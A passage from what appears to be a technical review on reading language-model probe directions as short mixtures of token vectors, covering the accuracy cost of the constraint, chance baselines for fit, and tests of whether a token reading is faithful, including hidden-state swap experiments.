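
Gentile and colleagues used COMP on the weights of CLIP, the image-and-caption model from the section on non-negative weights. They broke the weight matrix of each attention head in the last four layers into its main directions and described each direction with phrases from ConceptNet, a database of over a million concepts. The phrases for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Those for another were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Together, the phrases in the second list clearly convey the idea of a pair, although no single phrase names it.

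To compare methods, Gentile and colleagues measured the cosine between each direction and its reconstruction from 5, 10, 20 or 50 phrases, and had a language model rate the coherence of each list of phrases from 1 to 5. Taking the nearest phrases gave coherent lists that fitted poorly, and longer lists barely improved the fit. Matching pursuit fitted well but mixed unrelated phrases even in lists of five. COMP, with $\kappa$ between 0.2 and 0.4, kept much of the coherence of the nearest phrases and fitted almost as well as matching pursuit. The same pattern held in all four layers. No method reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 phrases.

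The coherence reward has a serious drawback for probes because it favours near-copies over combinations of unrelated concepts. The "red triangle" probe from the first section is (2, 1, 0), scaled to length one. Once "red" is on the list, "triangle" has a dot product of 0.45 with the residual but gets no reward, because it has no resemblance to "red". The near-copy "Red" has a dot product of zero with the residual but gets a reward of $0.98\kappa$. If $\kappa$ exceeds 0.46, just above the range that Gentile and colleagues tested, COMP adds "Red" instead of "triangle", and the refit gives "Red" a weight of zero. The resulting list is coherent but leaves out "triangle", which is half of the description.

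COMP is safer for this purpose if the researcher merges near-copies beforehand and considers only tokens with a clearly positive dot product with the residual. The researcher can then compare the result with the list at $\kappa = 0$ to see what was lost by favoring coherence. If the $\kappa = 0$ list contains a second group of related words that COMP dropped, the probe probably responds to both groups, and the $\kappa = 0$ list is the better description.

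## What accuracy the constraint costs

A short token mixture rarely matches a probe exactly, so classifying texts with the mixture is usually somewhat less accurate. None of the closest studies trains a probe inside the cone of token vectors and reports its accuracy, so the evidence comes from other restrictions on probes or hidden states. It suggests that the loss could be a few percentage points for properties such as a text's topic. It is unclear how well tokens can detect relations, such as who did what to whom.

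### A fair comparison

To measure the cost, a researcher would train four probes on the same texts, using hidden states from the same layer and position:

- an unconstrained probe;
- a sparse probe on at most $k$ token scores, with weights of either sign;
- a sparse probe on at most $k$ token scores, with non-negative weights;
- a sparse non-negative probe on at most $k$ vectors from a random dictionary of the same size.

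Each probe needs its own bias and a separately tuned penalty, if it uses one. Otherwise a constrained probe may be less accurate only because it uses settings that suited the unconstrained one.

If the token vectors span the whole space, the accuracy gap between the unconstrained probe and the signed sparse probe measures the effect of sparsity alone. Signed weights on unlimited tokens can then produce any direction, so the unconstrained probe is equivalent to a signed token probe with no limit on $k$. The vectors may not span the space if the dictionary is heavily pruned or if they are J-lens vectors from an early layer. The researcher can check by training a signed probe on all the token scores, which should be about as accurate as the unconstrained probe if the vectors span the space.

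The difference in accuracy between the signed and non-negative sparse probes isolates the effect of sign. Because a signed probe is equivalent to the two-list probe from the previous section, this difference is the accuracy a researcher loses by reporting one list instead of two. It can change when the class labels are swapped, so the non-negative probe is worth training with both labellings. It also depends on whether the vectors are centred, for the reasons given earlier.

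Comparison with the random dictionary shows how much the words themselves contribute. The random vectors should have the same average and covariance as the token vectors, and the researcher should select from them by the same procedure. With so many candidates, some will fit the training texts by luck. Suppose there are 16 training texts, eight in each class. A token whose scores are unrelated to the label has a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking all eight positive texts above all eight negative ones. If the scores of Gemma-2's 256,000 tokens were independent, about 20 tokens would do so. A random dictionary offers just as many lucky matches. If the token probe does no better than the random one on new texts, its accuracy is not evidence that its word list describes the property.

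The comparison can also include a fifth entry, a mixture fitted to an existing probe. It will usually be less accurate than a mixture trained on the labels with the same $k$, because it is fitted to the probe's scores rather than the labels. If a ten-token mixture trained on the labels reaches 95% and the ten-token mixture that best matches the probe reaches only 80%, then words can detect the property, but the probe detects it in some other way.

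### How much accuracy a partial match keeps

Accuracy falls more slowly than the quality of the fit. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the hidden states in each follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the original probe is the best linear one. Let $D$ be the distance between the probe's average scores for the two classes, in within-class standard deviations. Let $c$ be the correlation, within a class, between the mixture's score and the probe's. With the best threshold, the mixture's accuracy is

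$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,D}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations. The formula follows from the fact that the best direction is the inverse covariance times the difference between the class averages, which makes the mixture's own separation exactly $cD$.

A probe with 98% accuracy has a $D$ of about 4.1. The table shows how accuracy changes as the mixture explains less of the probe's within-class variance, $c^2$.

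| Within-class variance explained | Accuracy of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 3.8% | 66% |

The last row uses the share that ten tokens captured by chance in the earlier calculation with random directions. It assumes that hidden states vary equally in all directions.

A mixture can therefore miss half of the variation in the probe's score within each class and lose only five points of accuracy. This is useful for anyone who wants a classifier made of words, but it makes a small loss of accuracy weak evidence that the words describe the probe. The faithfulness tests in the next section therefore compare the mixture's scores with the probe's.

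Easy tasks hide the cost almost completely, because all four probes may score above 98%. Error rates are more revealing there, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of mistakes. To compare tasks with different chance levels, one can report the share of above-chance accuracy that the mixture retains:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{mixture's accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{probe's accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

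If the constraint lowers a probe's accuracy from 98% to 93% and chance is 50%, the probe keeps about 90% of its accuracy above chance. With 1,000 test texts, the standard error of an accuracy near 93% is about 0.8 points, so measuring a small gap reliably requires comparing the probes on the same texts and repeating the comparison over several random splits.

### Probes limited to directions that change the output

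Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, restricted the probe direction itself, though to a subspace rather than a cone. To make probes better for steering, they kept only the directions along which a small change to the hidden state has a large effect on the model's output.

Let $j_t$ be the gradient of token $t$'s logit with respect to the hidden state $h$, and $p_t$ the probability that the model gives the token. Moving the state along a direction $v$ changes each logit by about $j_t \cdot v$. If all the logits rise equally, the probabilities stay the same, so what matters is how much the changes vary between tokens. Shafran and Geva measure this with the matrix

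$$G_h = \sum_t p_t\,(j_t - \bar{\jmath})(j_t - \bar{\jmath})^\top, \qquad \bar{\jmath} = \sum_t p_t\, j_t$$

The quantity $v^\top G_h v$ (written here in an equivalent form) is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. For each concept and layer, they averaged $G_h$ over texts and over the effects on the current and next seven predictions. They kept up to 128 leading directions of the average and trained a probe by gradient descent, projecting its weights back onto the subspace spanned by those directions after every step.

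The subspace is more closely related to tokens than its purpose suggests, because each $j_t$ is a token vector carried back through the Jacobian of one text. A J-lens vector is an average of such vectors over texts. But $G_h$ squares the effects before averaging them, so opposite effects in different texts add up instead of cancelling. In the two-text example from the section on token vectors, every J-lens vector had a zero in the second dimension, though this subspace would include that dimension.

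The experiments covered 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes built from 128 directions had a median detection accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for unconstrained probes. The drop is modest given that the constrained probes use only 128 of several thousand dimensions, although the error rate rises by more than half, from 6.2% to 9.6%. However, steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, on a measure that combines how strongly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is.

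Ordinary probes evidently get some of their accuracy from directions that hardly affect what the model produces next. The J-lens vectors of tokens represent effects on the output, so a mixture of them is likely to describe those directions badly. The mixture could therefore lose a few points of accuracy even if it described everything in the probe that affects the output.

The result gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy a token mixture would lose. Shafran and Geva's "causal probe" can use all 128 directions with weights of either sign, whereas a readable mixture has perhaps ten tokens and no negative weights. The directions also come from texts about the concept being probed, while a token dictionary is the same for every probe. The baselines were standard probes, differences of class averages and a trained steering method. None was a random 128-dimensional subspace, so the comparison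 does not show how well one would detect the same concepts.

### Features built from the unembedding matrix

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) come closer to measuring sparsity with a comparison on Gemma 3-4B. They subtract an average from each hidden state and keep only the sign of each dimension. They look for groups of tokens whose unembedding vectors have the same signs in many dimensions. Starting from "France", for example, their method separates a group of words for its capital from a group of neighbouring countries. Each group defines a feature, which consists of the dimensions where its tokens agree and the expected sign of each. The feature's score for a hidden state is the share of those dimensions with the expected sign, so a feature with 40 dimensions scores 0.75 when 30 match.

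Building this dictionary required no training and no text. Nalagatla and colleagues merged the features down to 16,000 and compared them with a trained sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, at a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model. The test used four datasets:

- ag_news, with news articles sorted by topic;
- dbpedia_14, with encyclopedia entries in 14 categories;
- europarl, where the task is to identify the language;
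- bias_in_bios, with short biographies labelled by occupation.

For each class, they averaged every feature's score over the document, ranked the features by how much these averages differed between the class and the rest, and fitted a logistic probe on the top $k$. The table shows averages over the four datasets and three random seeds.

| $k$ | Trained autoencoder | Dictionary from the unembedding matrix | Above-chance accuracy retained |
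|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 92% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 88.0% | 94% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 92.1% | 97% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 93.6% | 98% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 94.5% | 99% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 94.6% | 100% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with an average chance level of roughly 25%. If the average chance level were 50%, the share retained at $k = 1$ would be 86%.

The untrained dictionary was less accurate than the trained autoencoder mainly when $k$ was small. The largest gap was on europarl with one or two features, where the autoencoder was almost perfect with two. On bias_in_bios the two dictionaries performed alike at every $k$, and on dbpedia_14 they tied at $k = 20$. Nalagatla and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to token mixtures. A trained autoencoder can have a single feature for sports articles, while features built from tokens detect particular kinds of word,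 so a probe has to add up several of them to recognise the topic. Going from one feature to ten raised accuracy by 9.9 points, but going from ten to fifty raised it by only one.

The same dictionary did worse at early layers. It matched separately trained autoencoders by $k = 50$ at three of four layers, but at layer 5 it trailed them by 3.2 points with one feature, 7.2 with ten and 3.2 with fifty. This fits the earlier observation that raw token vectors carry little information about early layers.

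Some of the shortfall at small $k$ came from centring. The main results use hidden states centred by subtracting the average for tokens shown on their own. On two datasets, subtracting the average over running text instead cut the gap at $k = 1$ from 5.9 points to 1.8 and removed it from $k = 5$ upwards. The two averages lead to opposite signs in almost half of the dimensions.

None of this tests non-negative mixtures. The logistic probe's description mentions no restriction on the signs of its weights, and its inputs are counts of matching signs, which are not linear functions of the hidden state. The comparison shows that features derived from tokens can compete with learned ones, but it includes no unconstrained probe, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either kind loses. It also lacks a dictionary of random sign patterns, which would help show how much depends on the tokens' meaning.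 Fifty random features, picked from 16,000 for their contrast between classes, might also do fairly well.

Another experiment in the same paper does include an unconstrained probe, on a dataset of toxic and harmless prompts. Nalagatla and colleagues used the labels to estimate how often each dimension is positive in each class, then classified new prompts by adding up the evidence from every dimension's sign. They measured AUC, the probability that a random toxic prompt scores above a random harmless one. Across eight models, the best AUC over layers ranged from 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for a trained linear probe. Discarding the size of every entry evidently lowers AUC only slightly, but this method still uses all the dimensions and does not describe the probe in terms of words.

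A third experiment does start from words. The researchers represented harm with a few terms for weapons and violence, took the sign pattern these words share at a given layer, and scored prompts by how well they matched it. The AUC reached 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers. With harmless prompts that use violent language, such as "kill a runaway process", it still reached 0.86 to 0.95 within the first 19% of the layers on seven of the eight models. A few words can evidently make a strong detector even without fitted weights. However, the pattern comes from hidden states rather than token vectors, and without a trained probe on the same prompts for comparison, we can't tell how much accuracy was lost.

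### Word mixtures of image vectors

The earliest evidence on non-negative word mixtures comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who wrote CLIP's image vectors as non-negative mixtures of word vectors (see the section on non-negative weights). In the published version of their paper, they use 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, and test how well a classifier works when the mixture replaces the original vector.

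Most of the tests use zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest text vector. With 20 to 35 words per image, the loss in accuracy depended heavily on the dataset.

| Dataset | Original image vectors | Word mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words, as many as CLIP's vectors have dimensions, accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the original on three other datasets, so the loss comes from the short lists rather than from the ban on negative weights. The loss was larger for retrieval, which takes more detail than classification because it requires distinguishing between similar images, such as two photographs of beaches. In an early version of the paper, Bhalla and colleagues report that recall fell by about 15% when they used roughly 50 words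 per image to match pictures with captions.

The study compared the word dictionary with random dictionaries of the same size. Word mixtures were often no closer to the original image vectors, by cosine similarity, than random mixtures were, but they were much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors also contain information unrelated to meaning, which words can't reproduce and classification doesn't need. Another, less flattering explanation is that a zero-shot classifier is itself built from text vectors, for phrases such as "A photo of a dog", so a dictionary of words contains something close to the classifier's own directions. Words have no such advantage with a trained probe, because it isn't built from text vectors.

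Accuracy also depended on which words the dictionary covered. Many ImageNet classes are animals with names like "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly. The equivalent case for a language model would be a probe for a concept whose name takes several tokens.

When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the cosine similarity improved only marginally. The chosen words also matched human captions less well, because negative weights often went to words for things absent from the image. This is the most direct evidence that the sign constraint can reduce accuracy only slightly. For the reason given earlier, though, a probe direction may need negative weights more than an image vector does.

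A linear probe trained on the original vectors scored 97% on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It still scored 96% when only three words represented each test image. On MIT States, which pairs objects with conditions, every version from four words to the full vector scored between 88.2% and 88.4%. These similar scores may mean that a few words preserve all the information the probe uses, or that the measure is insensitive. Repeating the probing task with a random dictionary would reveal such insensitivity.

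### Who did what to whom

A token-based restriction has its worst result on a task where a list of words ought to fail. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words with the roles swapped. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell who acts and who is acted upon, using Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. For each model they wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs, such as teacher and student. They varied the word order and grammatical construction so that a person's position in the sentence did not reveal the role.

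They trained linear probes on four versions of the hidden state, about three-quarters of the way through each model:

- the full state;
- its J-space component, a non-negative mixture of up to 16 J-lens vectors;
- the remainder after subtracting that component;
- the state's projection onto 16 random dimensions.

The table gives the accuracy at the end of the sentence, where chance is 50%.

| Version of the hidden state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
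|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

On every model, probes were less accurate on the J-space component than on the random projection, while they kept nearly all their accuracy on the remainder. Tuning the penalty raised accuracy to at most 64.5% on the J-space component and to between 67.8% and 72.4% on the random projection. Nonlinear probes also did better on the random projection.

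The near-perfect scores for the full state come from probes tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, every version fell below chance at the end of the sentence, including the full state at 28.3%, so the original probe at that position was not a general detector of roles. At the position of the person's own name, transfer to a new pair was above chance but weak. The full state scored 59.4% to 64.4%, the random projection 57.5% to 71.3%, and the J-space component 51.0% to 52.4%. On Qwen, the random projection beat the full state by 12 points, which suggests that three pairs are too few to make small differences meaningful.

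These scores do not show that a token mixture would fail as a probe for roles, because the restriction applies to the hidden state rather than to the probe. For a fixed projection $P$ the two are equivalent, since

$$w \cdot (P h) = (P w) \cdot h$$

and a probe trained on 16 random dimensions is simply a probe confined to those dimensions. Matching pursuit, however, picks different tokens for each hidden state, and the equivalence breaks down.

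Suppose the token "doctor" has the vector (1, 0) and "agent" has (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state is (3, 0.2) when the doctor acts and (3, −0.2) when someone acts on the doctor. With a limit of one token, pursuit chooses "doctor" both times and replaces both states with (3, 0), so no probe can recover the doctor's role from the result. On the original states, "agent" scores 1.96 when the doctor acts and 1.64 when someone acts on the doctor, so a probe consisting of that single token, with a threshold of 1.8, would classify both states correctly.

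A token can be useful to a probe even if its share of the hidden state is too small for pursuit to select it. If the J-lens vectors span the space at the layer in question, signed weights on all of them would recover the full probe's accuracy. How much of that accuracy remains with ten tokens and non-negative weights is an open question. The random projection is also a looser control than a random dictionary, because it uses the same 16 dimensions for every sentence, while pursuit could select from the whole vocabulary for each one.

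Training the four probes from the start of this section on these 2,400 sentences would answer the question directly. This would require only the token scores of the original hidden states. The researchers should use more than three pairs of people so that the unconstrained probe has a chance to learn the role itself.

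## Testing whether a reading is faithful

A researcher who publishes a token mixture for a probe may be claiming any of three things:

- *reconstruction*: the numbers in the mixture are close to the numbers in the probe direction;
- *score agreement*: the mixture and the probe give similar scores to texts that played no part in the fit;
- *use*: the model itself relies on the direction, in the way the tokens suggest.

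The cosine between the two directions measures reconstruction when compared with the cosine expected by chance. The share of score variance explained on new texts measures score agreement. To test use, the researcher must change hidden states and observe what the model does.

A reading can pass one of these tests and fail the next. An exact reconstruction always gives the same scores as the probe, but a close one may not, because even a small error can lie along a direction in which hidden states vary most. Matching scores also don't show that the model uses the probe's direction. Suppose a hidden state has two entries that are always equal in ordinary text and high when the text is French, and that later layers read only the first. A probe with the direction (0, 1) detects French perfectly. If the raw token vector for "French" is also (0, 1), it reconstructs the probe exactly and gives every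 text the same score as the probe does. But changing the second entry can reverse the probe's answer without affecting what the model writes.

The J-lens vector for "French", which is computed from effects on the output, would be (1, 0) in this model. It agrees with the probe on every ordinary text, although its cosine with the probe is zero. A reading can therefore be right even if it reconstructs the probe poorly.

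### What cosine to expect by chance

An earlier section gave rough figures for how well Gemma-2's tokens would match a random direction by chance. To derive such figures, take an idealised dictionary of $n = 128{,}000$ random unit vectors in $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, and a random probe direction. The cosine between the probe and one token is close to normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64$. The largest of 128,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 4.45 standard deviations above the mean, so the best single match has a cosine of

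$$\frac{4.45}{64} \approx 0.07$$

For other sizes, $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$ is a convenient estimate, though slightly high (0.076 here).

Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared cosines of the chosen tokens roughly add up. If all 25 picks of a greedy search matched the probe as well as the first, the mixture would reach

$$\sqrt{25} \times 0.07 = 0.35$$

This is an upper limit, because the search picks the best tokens first. The 25th-closest token has a cosine of about 0.055. The squares of the 25 highest cosines sum to roughly 0.09, which gives the mixture a cosine of about 0.30. A 25-token list with a cosine of 0.3 may therefore be due to chance, even if its words look sensible.

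Unlike a random dictionary, a real one contains near-copies, which reduce the number of distinct candidates. This matters little, because a dictionary a third of the size would lower the best single match only from 0.070 to 0.066. It matters more if the token vectors are concentrated in one part of the space, because a probe in that part will then match them better by chance.

For the covariance-weighted fit, only the dimensions in which hidden states vary appreciably count. If hidden states varied equally in 400 dimensions and not at all in the rest, the best single token's scores would have a correlation of 0.22 with those of a meaningless probe. Twenty-five tokens together would explain more than half of the variance in the probe's scores.

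To measure how well a direction can be fitted by chance, the researcher needs to run the same fitting procedure with the same dictionary, first on perhaps 100 random directions and then on 100 probes trained on the same texts with shuffled labels. The shuffled probes are the fairer comparison because logistic regression builds its direction by adding and subtracting hidden states, even when the labels are meaningless. Token vectors may fit such a direction better than they fit a random one. A reading deserves attention only if the real probe's fit is better than the fits of nearly all the shuffled probes.

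Another baseline keeps the probe and rotates the whole dictionary at random. The rotation preserves every angle between token vectors, including those between near-copies, but destroys the vectors' relation to the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors when testing attention heads. The paper also uses random directions to decide how many tokens a hidden state contains. It adds J-lens vectors until the next one improves the fit no more than a random direction would. This happens at about 25 vectors in the middle layers, and the paper's usual limit on $k$ comes from this result.

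### Agreement on unfamiliar text

Held-out texts from the same source as the training texts make an easy test. The residual $r$ may have little effect on them only because their hidden states hardly vary along it. If a new kind of text has an average hidden state $\bar h'$ and a covariance $\Sigma'$, the average gap between the two scores and the share of variance explained become

$$\text{gap} = r \cdot (\bar h' - \bar h), \qquad \text{explained} = 1 - \frac{r^\top \Sigma' r}{w^\top \Sigma' w}$$

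where $\bar h$ is the average on the texts used to fit the mixture and its bias.

One mixture for the earlier probe (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) reproduces the first two entries and omits the third. On product reviews, where all three dimensions have a variance of 1, the mixture explains 97% of the variance in the probe's score. On legal contracts, where the third dimension has a variance of 25, it explains 54%. If the average third entry is also 10 higher in contracts, the probe's average score rises by 2 and the mixture's doesn't change. This shift is more than one standard deviation of the probe's score, so the two could classify many contracts differently even if they classified nearly every review the same way.

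The researcher should report the gap, the explained variance and the share of texts on which the probe and the reading reach the same decision, because each can be good while another is bad. None of these requires labels, so the comparison is easy to repeat on other topics, languages, formats and lengths. Reading the fifty texts with the largest disagreements is often more useful than the averages. If those texts are all in capitals, or all contain code, the list is missing something the probe responds to.

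### What the residual detects

The residual is a direction, so the researcher can use it as a classifier. If $r \cdot h$ separates the two classes on new texts, the token list omits part of what makes the probe work. In the "red triangle" example, a mixture containing only "red" leaves a residual that detects triangles.

Even a good mixture will usually leave a residual that beats chance. Under the assumptions of the accuracy formula in the previous section, and with the mixture scaled to fit the probe's score as well as possible within each class, a mixture that explains a share $c^2$ of the within-class variance leaves a residual with an accuracy of

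$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}\;D}{2}\right)$$

If a probe has 98% accuracy and a mixture explains 90% of its variance, the residual is still 74% accurate. If the mixture explains 50% of the variance, the mixture and the residual are equally accurate, and a researcher could just as reasonably call either one the probe's main content.

A stricter version of the test checks whether adding $r \cdot h$ to the mixture's score improves its accuracy, since the residual may only duplicate what the tokens already detect. A weaker test is to remove the chosen tokens' directions from the hidden states and train a new probe on what is left. The new probe will often succeed whichever tokens were chosen, because models store most properties redundantly. In Dawlah and colleagues' experiment on who did what to whom, probes kept nearly all their accuracy after such a removal.

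Gurnee and colleagues examined residuals of this kind for four properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. Each probe was a difference between average hidden states. They removed the probe's J-space component, a mixture of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and tested the residual on 24 texts per property. The residual still detected each property, with its score shifting by three to six standard deviations on texts that had the property.

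They then gave the model a text without the property and told it to imagine that the property was present, for instance that some JavaScript was Python. The J-lens score of "python" typically rose by several standard deviations, while the remainder stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Conversely, a past-tense sentence moved the remainder of the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. In this model, a token list headed by "past" would therefore describe something closer to the model thinking about the past tense than to a sentence being written in it, even though the list would look like an excellent reading of a tense probe.

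### Tokens that cancel noise

A token list can mislead even when the reconstruction is perfect, because a probe gives weight to any dimension that improves its accuracy, including ones that carry no information about the property. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Stefan Haufe and colleagues, 2014) explains this for classifiers of brain recordings, and the argument applies to any linear classifier.

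Suppose that a hidden state has two entries. The first is the text's sentiment $s$ plus the amount of restaurant content $f$, and the second is $f$ alone:

$$h = (s + f,\; f), \qquad w = (1, -1), \qquad w \cdot h = s$$

The best sentiment probe subtracts the second entry to remove the restaurant content from the first. The second entry has a large weight although it has nothing to do with sentiment.

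Now let the token vectors be "tasty" at (1, 0) and "software" at (0, −1), which points away from restaurants. The probe is exactly "tasty" plus "software". Its score doesn't depend on the topic, because the "software" term cancels the restaurant content that contributes to the score of "tasty". A reader who saw only the two tokens would wrongly conclude that the probe favours praise for food and anything about software.

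Dropping the odd-looking word makes the reading less faithful. If $s$ and $f$ are independent and have equal variance, "tasty" alone explains only half of the variance in the probe's score, and it responds to restaurant reviews whether they are good or bad. Shortening the list can therefore mix up two features that the probe had learned to separate.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into a *pattern*, which describes how the hidden state changes as the probe's score rises:

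$$\text{pattern} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

In the example, the pattern is (1, 0), and the restaurant entry has disappeared. But the pattern is a displacement of the hidden state, so reading it in tokens has the same difficulties described earlier for steering vectors. The pattern also does not describe how the probe computes its score.

A simpler check is to compute the correlation between each listed token's score and the probe's score on new texts. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 for "tasty" and zero for "software". A token with a substantial weight and a correlation near zero is probably cancelling something, and the published list should mark it. Differences between class averages don't contain this kind of correction, so results on them may look cleaner than results on trained probes.

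### Asking readers to predict the probe

People are good at finding a theme in a list of words, even when the list is random. A blind test checks whether the theme they find is correct. The researcher gives readers the tokens and weights, then shows them pairs of new texts and asks which text in each pair the probe scores higher. With pairs, readers don't need to know the probe's threshold. The readers can be people or a language model, as long as they don't see the probe's scores.

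Some of the pairs should contain two texts from the same class. A reader who guesses from the list that the probe detects positive sentiment will do well on pairs of one positive and one negative review, even if the list is no more informative than the probe's name. Pairs of positive reviews with very different scores are harder, as are pairs that include a text the probe gets wrong. As a comparison, other readers should see only the probe's name, or the token list of an unrelated probe. With 200 pairs, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so a single group needs about 57% to be clearly better than chance.

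The test would catch the "software" problem, because readers would wrongly expect software reviews to score high. It also catches tokens whose scores don't follow their ordinary meaning, which comparing the mixture with the probe can't reveal.

The closest published equivalent, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), breaks a neuron's weight vector into directions called *vocabulary channels*. Its method, ROTATE, uses no text. It rotates the weight vector until the token scores have high *kurtosis*, meaning that a few tokens score far above or below the rest, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original vector. ROTATE then hides the tokens it has found and repeats the search, 50 times per vector in the main experiments.

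A language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that activated it most. A second model was given a text that activated the neuron and five descriptions, one of the channel that best matched the text and four from other neurons. It chose the correct description 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 20% by chance. With descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, it was correct 36% to 49% of the time.

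Avrahamy and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by having a language model write 40 texts that matched each description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated its neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of autoencoder features. Random descriptions passed 17% to 25% of the time, well above the 5% that the significance threshold might suggest, so comparing against them was essential. This version of the test would take little compute to run on a probe.

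On Gemma-2, a simpler baseline did no better than chance. It repeatedly took the neuron's top-scoring tokens, hiding each batch before taking the next. However, both tests used descriptions based partly on example texts, so they don't show how well a reader could predict a neuron, let alone a probe, from tokens alone.

### Changing the hidden states

None of the tests so far involves changing the model. To test use, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside it. For two J-lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, they put the vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, computed how much of each the hidden state contained, and swapped the amounts:

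$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\,(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed its answer to rugby.

This shows that J-lens vectors can affect the answer, but another direction for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component of 16 tokens and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's squared length. They then repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same size. They counted a swap as successful if the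 new concept entered the model's five most likely answers.

A second experiment used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the intermediate step is "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers represented each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracting the average over all intermediates. They call the result a probe, although they train no classifier. The probe's J-space component, using 25 tokens, typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its squared length. In this experiment, a swap counted as successful only if the new answer became the most likely one.

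| Vectors swapped | Naming a chosen item | Questions with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the concepts' own tokens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control for the possibility that changing the remainder could lead later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the J-space. The researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared. This suggests that most of the effect had passed through the J-space.

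The results also show that how well a component reconstructs a vector can be a very poor predictor of whether the model uses it. A component with 10% to 15% of the squared length has a cosine of 0.32 to 0.39 with the whole vector, only slightly above the 0.30 expected by chance in the idealised dictionary. This comparison is loose because it depends on the size of Sonnet 4.5's hidden states. Yet swapping this component changed the answer more than twice as often as swapping the remainder.

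Because the naming experiment scales both parts to the same length, it compares their effects per unit of length, not how much each contributes in normal operation. A component with 6% to 7% of the squared length is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so equal scaling strengthens it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. In a related experiment that partly addresses this concern, the researchers added each part to the hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The remainder seldom produced a correct report, even at several times the strength that worked best for the J-space component.

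The naming experiment is also somewhat circular, because it measures whether the model produces particular tokens, and J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that make those tokens more likely. The questions with an unstated step are better evidence, since the model never has to say "spider". Tests of a probe's token list need the same precaution. Adding the mixture for "great" and "lovely" to the hidden states will probably make the model write those words, whether or not it normally uses that direction to judge sentiment. A better test is whether the model's star rating for a review changes.

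Whether the model uses a token's vector also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was evident but not stated, and replaced the J-lens vector for that language with another language's, for instance "Spanish" with "French". The model then named the wrong language and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all these tasks, so even a correct token in a reading may have no bearing on what the model is doing.

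For a trained probe, the equivalent experiment would start from the difference between the class averages, because a probe direction is not a displacement. The researcher would split that difference into a mixture and a remainder, then compare their effects with those of a random direction and an unrelated probe's mixture, all at the same size. Beforehand, the researcher should write down the expected change in behaviour, using only the token list. Gurnee and colleagues did not run this experiment on trained classifiers. Their results concern J-lens vectors, so those results don't establish that the model uses a given probe in the way its tokens suggest.

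### The invited reviews

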